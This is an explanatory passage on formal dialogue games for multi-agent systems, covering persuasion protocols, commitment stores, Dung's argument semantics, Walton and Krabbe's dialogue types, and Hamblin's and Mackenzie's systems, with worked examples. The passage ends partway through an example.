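# Dialogue games and argumentation-based communication between autonomous agents

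## What a dialogue game between agents consists of

A dialogue game is a conversation that follows explicit rules. The rules specify the kinds of utterance allowed, when a participant may make each one, what it commits the speaker to, when the conversation ends and what counts as its outcome. Philosophers first used such games to study human dispute. Computer scientists now use them mainly to design communication between autonomous agents, which are programs that make their own decisions, react to events in their environment, pursue goals and take account of other agents. Two or more interacting agents form a multi-agent system.

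In *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, McBurney and Parsons give the example of a network of water monitors, each responsible for flood control in one part of a region. A monitor can take readings, exchange messages with other monitors and open a sluice. Some measures work only if several monitors act together, and for these the monitors have to agree on whether and how to act.

Auctions are a common way to get programs to agree, and designers can often prove things about the result, for instance that no participant could do better without another doing worse. But a bidder cannot normally give its reasons for a bid or a refusal. Suppose one monitor asks its downstream neighbour to take more water. If the neighbour refuses without explanation, the first monitor can improve its offer or give up. If the neighbour adds that its channel is full, the first monitor can compare that with its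 own readings, dispute it, or propose a release tomorrow. McBurney and Parsons think it reasonable to suppose that agents who can give reasons will reach agreement more often, which is plausible, but they do not present it as a finding.

General-purpose agent languages let programs exchange facts as well as offers. In the best known, KQML and FIPA ACL, every message has two layers: the content, such as "it is raining today", and a wrapper that marks the type of move, such as *inform*. The type of move is called a locution, and FIPA ACL has 22 of them. McBurney and Parsons (2009) argue in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* that a general-purpose language gives agents too many choices at each turn, so the number of possible conversations becomes very large. A dialogue game keeps the two layers but limits when agents may use each locution.

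Philosophers have studied rule-governed disputation since at least Aristotle, and medieval philosophers did so at length. The modern formal study probably began with two publications by Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971, which called the subject "formal dialectic". For about twenty years, only philosophers and argumentation theorists worked on it. According to *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, by the computer scientist Prakken, several branches of computing took it up in the early 1990s. Artificial intelligence used it to handle reasoning with limited resources, and AI and law used it to model fair procedure. Tutoring software and then multi-agent systems also adopted it. A recent review of applications by Xydis, Castagna and colleagues covers both programs built on these formal models and programs that draw more on chatbots.

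### A dispute about a car

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) compares the main systems for persuasion, a type of dialogue in which the participants try to resolve a difference of opinion. The other types in the usual classification are negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information seeking and quarrel. The paper uses one small example throughout, in which Paul and Olga disagree about whether Paul's car is safe. In the table, P marks Paul's moves and O marks Olga's, and the last column gives the earlier move that each one answers.

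| Move | In words | Formal move | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | My car is safe. | claim *safe* | |
| O2 | Why is your car safe? | why *safe* | P1 |
| P3 | Since it has an airbag. | *safe* since *airbag* | O2 |
| O4 | That is true, | concede *airbag* | P3 |
| O5 | but this does not make your car safe. | claim *not safe* | P1 |
| P6 | Why does that not make my car safe? | why *not safe* | O5 |
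| O7 | Since the newspapers recently reported on airbags expanding without cause. | *not safe* since *newspapers: "explode"* | P6 |
| P8 | Yes, that is what the newspapers say, | concede *newspapers: "explode"* | O7 |
| P9 | but it proves nothing, since newspapers are an unreliable source on technology. | *so what* since *newspapers not reliable* | O7 |
| O10 | Still, your car is not safe, since its maximum speed is very high. | *not safe* since *high maximum speed* | P6 |
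| P11 | OK, I was wrong that my car is safe. | retract *safe* | O2 |

Olga and Paul attack each other's arguments in different ways. Olga's arguments in O7 and O10 support the opposite conclusion, that the car is not safe, which the philosopher John Pollock called rebutting. Paul's argument in P9 denies that Olga's premise, which he has just conceded, gives any reason for her conclusion, but it supports no conclusion of its own about the car. Pollock called this undercutting. Olga never answers P9. She returns to Paul's question in P6 and gives a second, independent answer, and if Paul cannot counter it, her first argument no longer matters.

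Translating a conversation into formal moves also changes it slightly. In ordinary English, O5 could mean only that an airbag is not enough, but Prakken formalises it as the stronger claim that the car is *not safe*, which Paul can then ask Olga to defend. P3 leaves a premise unstated, something like "cars with airbags are usually safe". Only some systems add such a premise to the speaker's commitments.

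### The parts of the system

Prakken's review breaks a dialogue system into parts, which stay the same from one type of dialogue to another. Besides an overall purpose, they are these:

- A topic language, the logical language for whatever the conversation is about (*safe*, *airbag*). It contains the negation of everything it can express.
- A communication language, whose elements are the utterances themselves: locutions applied to statements or arguments in the topic language.
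- Participants, who may have roles. In persuasion a proponent has a positive view of the disputed statement, an opponent doubts it, and any third party is neutral. Doubt is enough to make an opponent, so Olga could have gone on asking "why" without ever claiming that the car is unsafe.
- In some systems a context, meaning knowledge that nobody may dispute during the dialogue, such as the relevant statutes in a lawsuit.
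- A logic for the topic language, which determines for example whether a participant's statements are consistent and whether the reasons given for a statement support it.
- Effect rules, which determine how each utterance changes the participants' commitments. The change depends only on the utterance and on the commitments just before it.
- A protocol, which determines the legal moves at every point.
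- Outcome rules. A negotiation yields an allocation of resources, a deliberation a decision on what to do, a persuasion dialogue a winner and a loser.

The central part of the system is the protocol, a function *P* that takes the context *K* and the dialogue so far *d*, which is a finite sequence of moves. It returns *P*(*K*, *d*), the set of legal next moves. A dialogue is legal if each of its moves was in the set that *P* returned at that point. The dialogue terminates when *P* returns the empty set.

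Designers often define the turn-taking rules separately, as a function from the dialogue so far to the participant or participants who may speak next. Some protocols pass the turn after every move. Paul and Olga's protocol must allow several moves per turn, because Olga makes two moves in a row at O4 and O5, and Paul does the same at P8 and P9. It must also allow more than one reply to the same move, since O7 and O10 both answer P6.

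McBurney and Parsons list slightly different parts. They add commencement rules, which define the circumstances in which a dialogue may start, and rules for what happens when commitments conflict, which they consider particularly important when one dialogue is nested in another. They have no outcome rules as such, and they object to the idea that a dialogue has a purpose, because they hold that only participants have goals and that someone may enter a negotiation to delay a deal. The lists differ partly because Prakken's scheme is meant for analysing and comparing dialogue systems, while theirs is meant for specifying a protocol that agents will run.

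### Locutions, replies and commitments

Authors use different names for the same moves (*assert* for *claim*, *challenge* for *why*), but most persuasion systems draw on these six. In the table, φ stands for any statement, S for a set of statements offered as reasons, and ψ for one statement in S.

| Locution | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
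| claim φ | asserts φ | why φ; claim not-φ; concede φ | adds φ |
| why φ | challenges φ and asks for reasons | φ since S; retract φ | none |
| concede φ | admits φ | none | adds φ |
| retract φ | declares no commitment, or no further commitment, to φ | none | removes φ |
| φ since S | gives S as reasons for φ | why ψ; concede ψ | adds at least the statements in S |
| question φ | asks for another participant's opinion on φ | claim φ; claim not-φ; retract φ | no standard rule |

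The usual replies explain the last column of the Paul and Olga table, except for P9. P11 retracts *safe*, and a retraction answers a "why", so it replies to Olga's question in O2, nine moves earlier. P9 answers an argument with a counterargument, which is not on the list of usual replies. Several systems whose logic works with competing arguments also allow that reply, and the example needs one of them.

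Each participant has a commitment store, a public record of what it is committed to. Paul's store gains *safe* at P1, *airbag* at P3, the newspaper reports at P8 and the unreliability of newspapers at P9. It loses *safe* at P11, but this does not commit him to *not safe*, because retracting a claim only means no longer maintaining it. At the end, Olga's store contains *airbag*, *not safe*, the newspaper reports and the high maximum speed.

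The effects of having a statement in one's commitment store vary between systems. In many, a speaker whose claim is challenged must give reasons for it or withdraw it. Prakken calls this an obligation only in a loose sense, since some protocols let a speaker postpone an answer or ignore a challenge that has become irrelevant. Strictly, a participant's only duty is to make a legal move on its turn.

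### Commitment is not belief, and the protocol is not a strategy

An agent's commitment store need not match its beliefs. For example, a defendant who knows he is guilty may publicly maintain his innocence throughout a trial, and his innocence is then one of his commitments even though he doesn't believe it. Hamblin called the store "a kind of *persona of beliefs*". An agent's private beliefs are in its belief base, the possibly inconsistent set of statements from which it reasons. Prakken's definitions assume no relation between the commitment store and the belief base.

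The protocol's designer must then decide whether the rules may depend on the belief base. A protocol has a public semantics if the set of legal moves never depends on what any participant believes. "No one may claim φ after claiming not-φ without first retracting it" is a public rule because anyone with the transcript can check it. FIPA ACL's rule for *inform* is not public, because a speaker may use that locution only for something it believes. A group of researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool built similar conditions, called attitudes, into their protocols. A "confident" agent may assert any statement for which it can construct an argument, while a "careful" agent must also be unable to construct a stronger counterargument. The protocols have matching attitudes for accepting another agent's assertions.

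Researchers disagree about what a protocol should enforce. Walton and Krabbe, and Prakken in his earlier work, want it to enforce only coherence, leaving each agent to decide how careful to be with its assertions. Others want it to enforce rational behaviour too, which lets designers prove more. Parsons and McBurney showed for one such protocol that if both parties end up committed to the disputed statement, it follows defeasibly (further information could overturn it) from their combined belief bases. The same circle of researchers showed that this can fail for another protocol. However, nobody can tell from the conversation alone whether an agent has followed rules about rational behaviour. A company that builds all the agents in a system can check by inspecting their belief bases, but rival companies whose agents negotiate with each other are unlikely to open theirs, which makes a sincerity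 rule hard to enforce between them.

The protocol returns a set of legal moves, and each participant's strategy is a function that chooses one of them whenever that participant has the turn. Olga could have put forward the argument about maximum speed directly after O7, leaving Paul with two attacks to answer at once. She could also have answered P9 by asking why newspapers are unreliable. Paul could have challenged the premise about speed instead of giving in, so his retraction does not show that he had no good reply left. Prakken takes this notion of strategy from game theory, along with the notion of a winning strategy, which achieves the participant's goal however the others play. Dialogue games are not quite the games that economists study because, as McBurney and Parsons point out, they assign no payoffs to winning and losing, and in some of them nobody wins or loses.

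### Argument graphs

The rules so far determine who may say what, but not which arguments are acceptable once everyone has spoken. For that, much of the field relies on Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). An argument is ordinarily a set of premises and a conclusion drawn from them. Dung ignored this internal structure and recorded only which arguments attack which, in a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

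*A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* (Caminada, 2008) works through an example with three arguments. Ralph normally goes fishing on Sundays, but on Mother's Day he visits his parents. In the spring of a leap year, however, his parents are away on holiday. Today is Sunday and Mother's Day, and it is a leap year.

- A: Ralph goes fishing, because it is Sunday.
- B: Ralph does not go fishing, because it is Mother's Day and he visits his parents.
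- C: Ralph cannot visit his parents, because it is a leap year and they are away.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. (Caminada writes "defeats". Many authors keep that word for an attack that succeeds after they have compared the strength of the two arguments. Here there are no strengths to compare, so the two words come to the same thing.)

Dung's central definition is that of defence. A set of arguments S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, and in a finite graph one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears:

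1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it can defend only arguments that have no attackers. C is the only one.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. C still has no attackers. A has one attacker, B, and C attacks B, so {C} defends A. B itself stays out, because its attacker is C and nothing in the set attacks C.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing changes, and the procedure stops.

The grounded extension is {A, C}, so Ralph goes fishing. B had defeated A, but C defeats B and so brings A back, which is called reinstatement. Without C, the first step would have given {B}, the second step would have changed nothing, and Ralph would be at his parents' house. A new argument can therefore change whether a conclusion is accepted without changing the argument for it. Caminada adds that reinstatement can cause problems, although most systems build it in directly or indirectly.

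The grounded extension is a cautious standard. For example, "Nixon is a pacifist, because he is a Quaker" and "Nixon is not a pacifist, because he is a Republican" attack each other. If there are no other arguments, the empty set defends neither, so the procedure stops at once and accepts nothing. Dung also defined less cautious standards, such as preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that have no internal attacks and defend all their members. The Nixon example has two preferred extensions, one for each argument.

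Dung summed up his principle as "The one who has the last word laughs best". The last word here is the argument left unanswered, whenever it was spoken, since a graph contains no speakers or turns. Olga keeps talking after P9 but never answers it. A graph represents one fixed body of information, whereas in a dialogue the information is spread among the participants and changes as they speak. Prakken describes two ways to use a graph in a dialogue. An agent can use one privately to decide what to believe or assert; the Toulouse and Liverpool group's "thoughtful" agent, for example, may claim only what an argument in its grounded extension supports. Or the designer can apply the graph publicly, at each stage, to everything the participants have put forward so far. In the second case the graph can help decide who wins, and the result then depends on which arguments the participants chose to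 bring up.

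## Choosing the type of dialogue

Before writing any rules, a designer has to know what kind of conversation they are for. Someone trying to win an argument may reasonably withhold facts that hurt their case, but two agents investigating a fault together both lose if either does that. Much of the work on agent dialogues therefore starts from a classification in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. They sort conversations by what the participants know at the start, what each wants, and what they want together. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the classification as a table, given here in slightly simpler words.

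| Type | Initial situation | Shared goal | Each participant's own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | conflicting points of view | resolve the conflict by talking | persuade the other |
| Inquiry | nobody knows the answer | more knowledge, and agreement on it | find a proof, or destroy one |
| Negotiation | conflicting interests, but a need to cooperate | make a deal | get the best deal for oneself |
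| Deliberation | a need for action | reach a decision | influence the decision |
| Information-seeking | one party lacks knowledge | spread knowledge and reveal positions | gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | conflict and antagonism | a provisional accommodation in the relationship | strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

McBurney and Parsons object that only participants have goals, so it is safer to read the third column as the outcome that the participants ostensibly joined the dialogue to reach.

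The type of dialogue determines some of its rules. In persuasion, a commitment means maintaining that something is true. In negotiation, according to Walton and Macagno, it is a concession of goods or services, made to get a comparable one in return. Participants in an inquiry generally cannot retract their commitments. A deliberation can end without general agreement, because someone in authority may make the decision.

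### Two agents and one van

Suppose that two software agents, North and South, schedule deliveries for two warehouses that share a single van. Small changes in what they know and want change the type of dialogue they need:

- North needs to know whether the van is free at noon, and South keeps the bookings. This calls for information-seeking.
- Neither knows whether the van can finish both rounds before closing time, but North knows the driving times and South knows the unloading times. They can work out the answer together in an inquiry.
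- North believes the brakes are unsafe and South believes they are fine, which is a case for persuasion.
- Both want the van at noon for their own customers. One could give up noon in return for tomorrow morning, so they negotiate.
- An urgent order arrives for the whole firm, and neither agent has a plan yet. They deliberate about what the van should do first.
- Yesterday's delivery failed, and each agent blames the other in front of the depot manager. This is an eristic dialogue, which designers have little reason to build.

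Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, use grids to match two parties' positions to types of dialogue. The first grid covers a single statement, which each party believes, disbelieves or has no view on. If they hold opposite views, they can try persuasion or simply disagree. If only one has a view, the other can seek information, and if neither has a view, they can hold an inquiry. The second grid covers an action instead of a statement, so inquiry becomes deliberation and information-seeking becomes what the paper calls plan-seeking. The third covers two possible actions, and negotiation appears in it only where one party wants both actions and the other wants neither.

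The third grid classes the dispute over the van at noon as persuasion or plain conflict, because North wants its own delivery made and not South's, and South wants the reverse. Yet the same paper defines negotiation as dividing a resource when it may not be possible to satisfy all the competing claims, and the van fits that definition. The grid records which actions each party favours but not why. North might convince South that North's delivery matters more if both agents care about the firm as a whole, but if each cares only about its own customers, South can agree with everything North says and still want the van.

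### Choosing from one agent's point of view

North also cannot inspect South's belief base to see which case it is in. Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005), in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, therefore restate the conditions for opening each type of dialogue from the opening agent's point of view. They call this agent A, the other agent B and the disputed statement *p*. A believes *p* if its grounded extension contains an argument for *p*.

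In their notation, B_A *p* means that A believes *p*, and I_A *p* means that A intends *p* to hold. W_A *p* is short for B_A *p* ∨ B_A ¬*p*, so it means that A has a view on *p* one way or the other. The conditions for information-seeking are then:

¬W_A *p*, I_A W_A *p*, and ¬B_A ¬W_B *p*.

A has no view on *p*, wants one, and does not believe that B has no view. The last condition is weaker than believing that B knows the answer. Cogan and her co-authors chose it because people who are hopelessly lost ask strangers for directions with no idea whether the strangers know the way.

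The new version also loosens the conditions for persuasion and inquiry. Earlier versions required A to believe that B also wanted to settle the question, but people get drawn into persuasion by doorstep evangelists without wanting to settle anything. For persuasion, A now needs only to believe *p* and want B to believe it. B can help with an inquiry without caring about the answer, as long as it responds truthfully and cooperatively. This makes A's choice easier because it no longer has to guess B's intentions.

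Laying out the conditions systematically also exposed gaps. Under Walton and Krabbe's definitions, an agent that already has a view on *p* can open only one type of dialogue about beliefs, persuasion. But people often ask about things they already believe, so Cogan and colleagues add several types of dialogue to cover this.

In a Verify dialogue, A wants to establish that B believes *p*, whatever A itself believes. A asks about *p*. If B asserts *p*, the dialogue succeeds, and otherwise it ends unsuccessfully. A teacher who asks a pupil a question to which the teacher knows the answer is verifying. (The label "unsuccessful" is a little harsh, since a teacher also learns something from a wrong answer.)

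In a Query dialogue, A wants B's argument as well as B's opinion. It begins like a Verify dialogue, but once B has asserted *p*, A always challenges it, whereas in the information-seeking protocol A challenges an answer only when it can't accept it. B must then state its reasons, and A accepts each one it can and challenges the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher already has a reason to attend a conference (his friends will be there) but wants a better one to give the chairman who would pay for the trip. A Query can also help an agent prepare for a later persuasion. Even a failed Query is useful then, because A has seen the weak points in B's case.

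In two more additions, Query2 and Query3, the agents build an argument jointly. Query2 resembles an inquiry but lets A start with an opinion. In Query3, A wants an argument for *p* whether or not *p* is true, much as a defence lawyer and a client look for arguments that the client is innocent.

For dialogues about beliefs, these types make rather little difference to the protocol. The paper gives the same steps for inquiry, Query2 and Query3, and only the conditions for starting differ. Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, in *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, had already noticed that their protocols for information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion share a core, in which one agent asserts something and the other accepts it if it can and otherwise challenges it, which obliges the first to give grounds. Cogan and her co-authors concede that the philosophical distinctions may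 be minor, but defend the new types on practical grounds, because an agent has to know when to open which dialogue. They started the work because they needed Verify for a project on delegation.

Their additions all concern beliefs, but researchers have also added types that concern actions. Atkinson, Girle and colleagues, in *Command Dialogues*, treat a command as a presumptive argument that a particular agent should do something. The argument comes with critical questions, and the answers may defeat it. An agent ordered to take the van over a bridge might ask whether the bridge is open.

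### Persuading someone to act, and deciding together

The type of dialogue matters much more when the subject is what to do. Persuasion can be about an action, although Walton once seemed to doubt this. It then closely resembles deliberation, because in both the participants propose options and argue for and against them. In *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Douglas Walton distinguish the two using two invented conversations in which Harry, Jane and George choose a restaurant. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food at the lowest cost, and Jane wants good, healthy food. These preferences and the facts about the restaurants are the same in both conversations.

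In the persuasion dialogue, Harry proposes the Thai Palace and has to satisfy the other two. He tells Jane that Thai food is healthy because it has lots of vegetables. George objects that they would need a cab at ten dollars each, and Harry replies that the total would still be no more than the price of a meal at La Zingara, the Italian restaurant. Jane and George give in, and all three go to the Thai Palace.

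In the deliberation, the three mention features that might matter, and nobody has to defend a restaurant. A feature counts once a second person endorses it. They settle on good food, atmosphere and wine, which leaves the Thai Palace and La Zingara. Harry then suggests La Zingara because it is closer, and they go there. The rule they agreed on omits Jane's concern for health, George's for cost and Harry's for Thai food.

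Both conversations are invented, so their different endings illustrate the difference between persuasion and deliberation but are not a finding. In persuasion, the person being persuaded decides by a private rule and is entitled to see it satisfied, so the persuader has a burden of proof. In deliberation, the participants construct a public rule as they talk, and nobody has a burden of proof.

The type of dialogue changes a move's preconditions (what it requires) and postconditions (its effects). In any dialogue, for example, a speaker may *concede* a statement only if another participant is committed to it and the speaker is not committed to its negation. In a persuasion, Jane must also have health as a condition in her private rule before she can concede that Thai food is healthy, and her concession puts that condition on record. In a deliberation, the same concession commits her to including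 health in the group's rule.

The *since* move, which gives a reason, also differs between persuasion and deliberation. A persuader can offer any reason that will convince the listener, so someone who likes a Thai restaurant because it is cheap can recommend it to a lover of Thai food for its cooking. In a deliberation, the speaker must find the option acceptable for the reason given, and another participant must already have introduced the criterion.

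### What goes wrong when the types are confused

During the deliberation, Jane says that Nosh, a fast-food restaurant, lacks atmosphere. According to Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, this commits her only to being willing to include atmosphere in the group's rule. If another participant mistakes the conversation for a persuasion dialogue, the same remark commits her to rejecting every restaurant without atmosphere, although her own rule mentions only good and healthy food. A designer who reuses a persuasion protocol for group decisions builds in this mistake, so participants must insist on every feature they mention, and their combined conditions may soon rule out every restaurant.

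The paper's formal rules do not fully avoid the problem. They give *claim* in a deliberation the same conditions as a claim by the person being persuaded. Read literally, they would put atmosphere into Jane's private rule. An implementer would do better to follow the informal account here.

The opposite mistake, using deliberation rules where persuasion rules are appropriate, takes away someone's right to decide. Suppose a shopper's agent and a seller's agent are discussing cameras. The shopper should be able to turn down any camera that fails her criteria, but in a deliberation the two agents construct the decision rule together, and it may omit some of her criteria and include some of the seller's. A seller whose camera fails the shopper's test therefore has a reason to steer the conversation towards deliberation. Persuasion and deliberation also call for different rules about disclosure.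 A persuader may conceal facts that favour a rival option, whereas people deliberating should want everyone's knowledge to be as complete as possible.

One way to tell the types apart is to ask whether the participants can make the decision themselves. Atkinson and her co-authors class online debates about whether colleges should ban fraternities as persuasion about an action, even though they sound like deliberations, because the debaters cannot impose a ban.

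### Real conversations are mixed

A common criticism of the classification is that few conversations belong to just one type. In an example from McBurney and Parsons, a buyer asks a seller for information, the seller tries to persuade the buyer that some feature is important, and then the two negotiate. They may not notice moving from one type to another. Greenwood and colleagues accept that most human dialogues are mixtures of the ideal types.

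Walton and Krabbe never claimed that their list was complete, and they described three mixed types: the debate, the committee meeting and the Socratic dialogue. Their disclaimer is a fair answer to anyone who finds a missing type, such as Verify. It is a weaker answer to the point about mixing, because the purchase would still be mixed if the list were longer. Walton and Macagno's better reply is that the types are normative models for evaluating real conversations, which are much more complex than the models. A designer can use the types in that way too, by writing a protocol for each one and separate rules for moving between them.

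People seldom say which type of dialogue they are having. Walton and Macagno repeat an example in which a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he answers, "Why should I?" She has opened a negotiation, but he responds as if she had made a claim that she must defend. Software agents can avoid this misunderstanding if their protocol requires them to agree on the type of dialogue before the first move.

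## Writing the rules for commitment, challenge and retraction

Two agents that have agreed on a type of dialogue still need to know what their statements commit them to. If North claims that the van's brakes are unsafe, the rules must specify whether South may ask why, what North must then reply, whether South's silence counts as acceptance, and whether North can retract the claim. Hamblin's two founding publications, the book *Fallacies* (1970) and the paper *Mathematical models of dialogue* (1971), gave the first modern answers.

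### Hamblin's legal dialogues

Hamblin started from the set D of all possible dialogues and tried to define the subset K of legal ones. *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (Mackenzie, 2011) explains that Hamblin did this one move at a time, much as Prakken's protocol function does. For example, if a participant asks "Is it the case that p?", the next event must be someone else saying "p", "It is not the case that p" or "I'm not sure that p". The rule doesn't require participants to believe their answers, so insincere answers are also legal.

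Logic further restricts what people may say next. Someone who has agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human may not deny that Socrates is mortal or ask for reasons to accept it, and must agree to it if asked. Withdrawing either premise restores those options. Mackenzie, who attended Hamblin's seminar, argues that Hamblin's real project was this way of understanding logic, and that fallacies were an illustration of it.

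Hamblin's main example is the Why-Because System with Questions. Two participants, White and Black, take turns, and each has a commitment store. The descriptions by Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, and by Pavlova (2017), in *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation*, give five locutions. "Why A?" and "No commitment A" work like the standard *why* and *retract*. The other three are:

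- "Statement A", a claim that, with some exceptions, adds A to both participants' stores and not only to the speaker's.
- "Question A, B, …", which asks which of several statements the hearer accepts. With some exceptions, it adds "A or B or …" to both stores.
- "Resolve A", which asks a hearer who is committed to both A and not-A to choose between them.

In Walton's simplified version, the hearer of "Why A?" has three legal replies: asserting A, declaring no commitment to A, or stating both B and B → A ("if B, then A"). The first is odd because repeating A gives no reason for it, and Walton later sums up the hearer's obligation as proving A or giving it up. A later system, DL3, set out in *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998), lets the hearer deny A instead, which makes more sense as an answer.

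The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that the duty to prove a claim or give it up doesn't apply to some claims, such as "I have ten fingers". A designer can allow for this by listing statements that nobody may challenge, much like the undisputed context in Prakken's scheme.

The commitment stores may contain contradictions until somebody objects. Pavlova uses an argument from Boethius that shows how much the outcome then depends on whether the respondent can retract an answer. A respondent agrees that existing things tend towards the good, denies that they are good in themselves, and agrees that everything tends towards its like. The last two answers imply that existing things do not tend towards the good, which contradicts the first. In a medieval game that Hamblin also reconstructed, the respondent can never withdraw an answer, so she loses. In the Why-Because system, White asks Black,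 the respondent, to resolve the contradiction, and Black withdraws the first answer and carries on.

Hamblin also defined some general properties that a designer can check, which McMaster University teaching notes on his book list. For instance, the rules should never require and prohibit the same act, or unconditionally force a speaker into a contradiction. A system is "semantically open" if its rules can never unconditionally force anyone to make a particular statement. The Why-Because system is open in this sense, but Walton (1993) points out a drawback in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, which is that a participant could reply "No commitment" to every question.

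Hamblin considered two stricter rules but did not make them compulsory. One allows "Why A?" only if the hearer is committed to A and the speaker is not. The other requires the reasons in the reply to be commitments of both participants already. Together they prevent circular arguments, because the reply to "Why p?" can use only statements that both accept, and neither participant may challenge those. But the second rule, which Hamblin called "unnecessarily strong", also prevents an agent from offering a reason that is new to the other. North could not cite this morning's brake test unless South had already accepted the result.

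### Mackenzie's DC

Mackenzie's own system, DC (1979), stops circular arguments while letting speakers introduce new reasons. According to Prakken, many later systems are said to be based on DC but borrow only some of its locutions, and the rest of it now looks unusual. DC's moves are claims, challenges, questions, retractions and demands to resolve. It has no separate *since* move, so a speaker gives a reason by making another claim in reply to a challenge.

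DC holds participants only to the immediate consequences of their commitments. For example, p, p → q and q → r immediately imply q, but they do not immediately imply r. An opponent who wants to hold someone to r has to get them to accept q first. This suits agents with limited time to reason, since they cannot be expected to see everything that follows from what they have said.

The commitment rules follow the principle that silence implies consent:

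- A claim of p commits the hearer as well as the speaker to p. The hearer can end this commitment only by challenging p.
- If the speaker claims q as a reason for p, both participants also become committed to q → p.
- A challenge to p commits the hearer to p, and puts the challenge itself, "why p", in the challenger's store.
- Nobody may claim a statement if "why" followed by that statement is in the hearer's store.

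A participant may demand a resolution in two situations. If the other participant's commitments are immediately inconsistent, that participant must retract one of them. If the other participant has challenged a statement that its own commitments immediately imply, it must either accept the statement or retract one of the commitments that imply it. Suppose South is committed to "the brake pads are thin" and "if the pads are thin, the brakes are unsafe". North claims that the brakes are unsafe, and South asks why. North can demand a resolution without giving a new reason, and South must then either accept that the brakes are unsafe or retract one of its two statements.

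Caminada points out in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* that this works only for rules without exceptions. In one of his examples, someone predicts a tax cut, and an opponent replies that it would cause a budget deficit, which would bring a fine from Brussels. The first speaker concedes the deficit but answers that France and Germany have deficits too, so the EU is unlikely to enforce the rule. DC's "resolve" leaves no room for such an exception. Caminada proposes another locution, "but then", which confronts the hearer with a normal consequence of its position and leaves the hearer to argue for an exception. This is easier for the questioner, who would have to defend the same rule if it were an ordinary claim. The locution is therefore fair mainly for principles that both sides already share, such as the law that binds two lawyers in the same jurisdiction.

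### How DC stops a circular argument

Mackenzie designed DC to prevent circular dialogues. The table applies DC's commitment rules to the standard example, in which White defends p with q and then tries to defend q with p.

| Move | White's store afterwards | Black's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| W1: claim p | p | p |
| B2: why p | p | why p |
| W3: claim q | p, q, q → p | why p, q, q → p |
| B4: why q | p, q, q → p | why p, why q, q → p |
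| W5: claim p | illegal | illegal |

At W1, Black becomes committed to p without speaking. B2 ends that commitment and puts "why p" in Black's store. W3 answers a challenge, so it adds q and the link q → p to both stores. If Black now changed the subject, it would remain committed to q and q → p, which immediately imply p, the statement it had challenged. Black instead challenges q, which removes q from its store. White cannot reply with p, because "why p" is still in Black's store and no player may claim a statement that the hearer has under challenge. White must find another reason for q or retract q.

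A longer circle fails in the same way, since each challenge stays on record. On its own, though, the rule is too strict, because Black might later accept other statements from which p follows, and White should then be able to use p again. DL3's definition of acceptable grounds, which Mackenzie discussed in 1984, therefore lets a speaker offer a challenged statement as a reason if it follows immediately from statements that the challenger accepts and is not committed to challenging.

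The rule also depends on wording. If White replies at W5 with a paraphrase of p, the paraphrase counts as a different statement in the logic, so the move is legal unless a participant has made the connection between the two explicit. Human speakers usually beg the question this way, by rewording the conclusion. This is less of a problem for software agents whose topic language has only one way to express each fact.

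### What DC leaves open

Mackenzie did not define when a DC dialogue ends or what its outcome is. Nor did he prove any properties of the system. Prakken thinks that this leaves the purpose of the dialogue unspecified, so that a designer could extend DC to several types of dialogue. It also leaves the conversation without a focus. DC restricts what may follow a question or a challenge and when a participant may demand a resolution, and apart from that the participants can say more or less what they like. Prakken gives this legal dialogue:

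1. White claims p.
2. Black claims q.
3. White asks whether r.
4. Black claims not-r.
5. White retracts s.

The statements can be unrelated, and White's last move retracts something that nobody has mentioned. Yet because silence counts as consent, both participants are now committed to p, q and not-r. Two agents that use DC unchanged can therefore acquire many shared commitments without discussing any of them. An agent that wants to avoid this has to challenge every claim it doubts.

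DC also distorts some ordinary exchanges. Each turn is a single move, so Olga can't both concede that Paul's car has an airbag and object in the same turn. And since DC doesn't record what each move replies to, it doesn't connect her point about the car's maximum speed with her earlier claim that the car is unsafe.

### Assertions and concessions

In *Commitment in Dialogue*, Walton and Krabbe define two persuasion systems that control commitments more closely. Their rigorous system, RPD, is for discussing what the participants' commitments logically imply, and resembles the logical games that Paul Lorenzen introduced. Their permissive system, PPD, is for disputes about the world, such as whether the van is safe, so it is more useful to agent designers.

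PPD distinguishes two kinds of public commitment, assertions and concessions. A participant that asserts a statement has to give an argument for it if challenged, while one that concedes a statement lets the other side use it but does not have to defend it. A concession can become an assertion. If South argues that the van will be back by one o'clock because the noon round is short, North can concede that the round is short without taking on a burden of proof. If North then uses "the round is short" as a premise of its own, North has asserted it. South cannot challenge the statement without first retracting it, because South is committed to it too.

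Each turn must deal with everything in the previous turn except the concessions. A participant must concede or challenge every premise of every argument, including the unstated premise that links the reasons to the conclusion. PPD also uses the participants' commitments to limit retraction:

- A retraction must succeed, which means that the speaker's remaining commitments must not still imply the retracted statement.
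- If a participant's commitments imply something that the other participant has asserted, it must concede that assertion or retract one of the commitments that imply it.

Prakken works through an abstract dialogue in which Black has to retract something for the second reason. In a version with the two delivery agents, South could first concede that the noon load is light, and North could then assert that a bicycle courier can do the noon round.

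1. South challenges North's assertion. It also argues that the van will be back by one, since the round is short and the roads are quiet.
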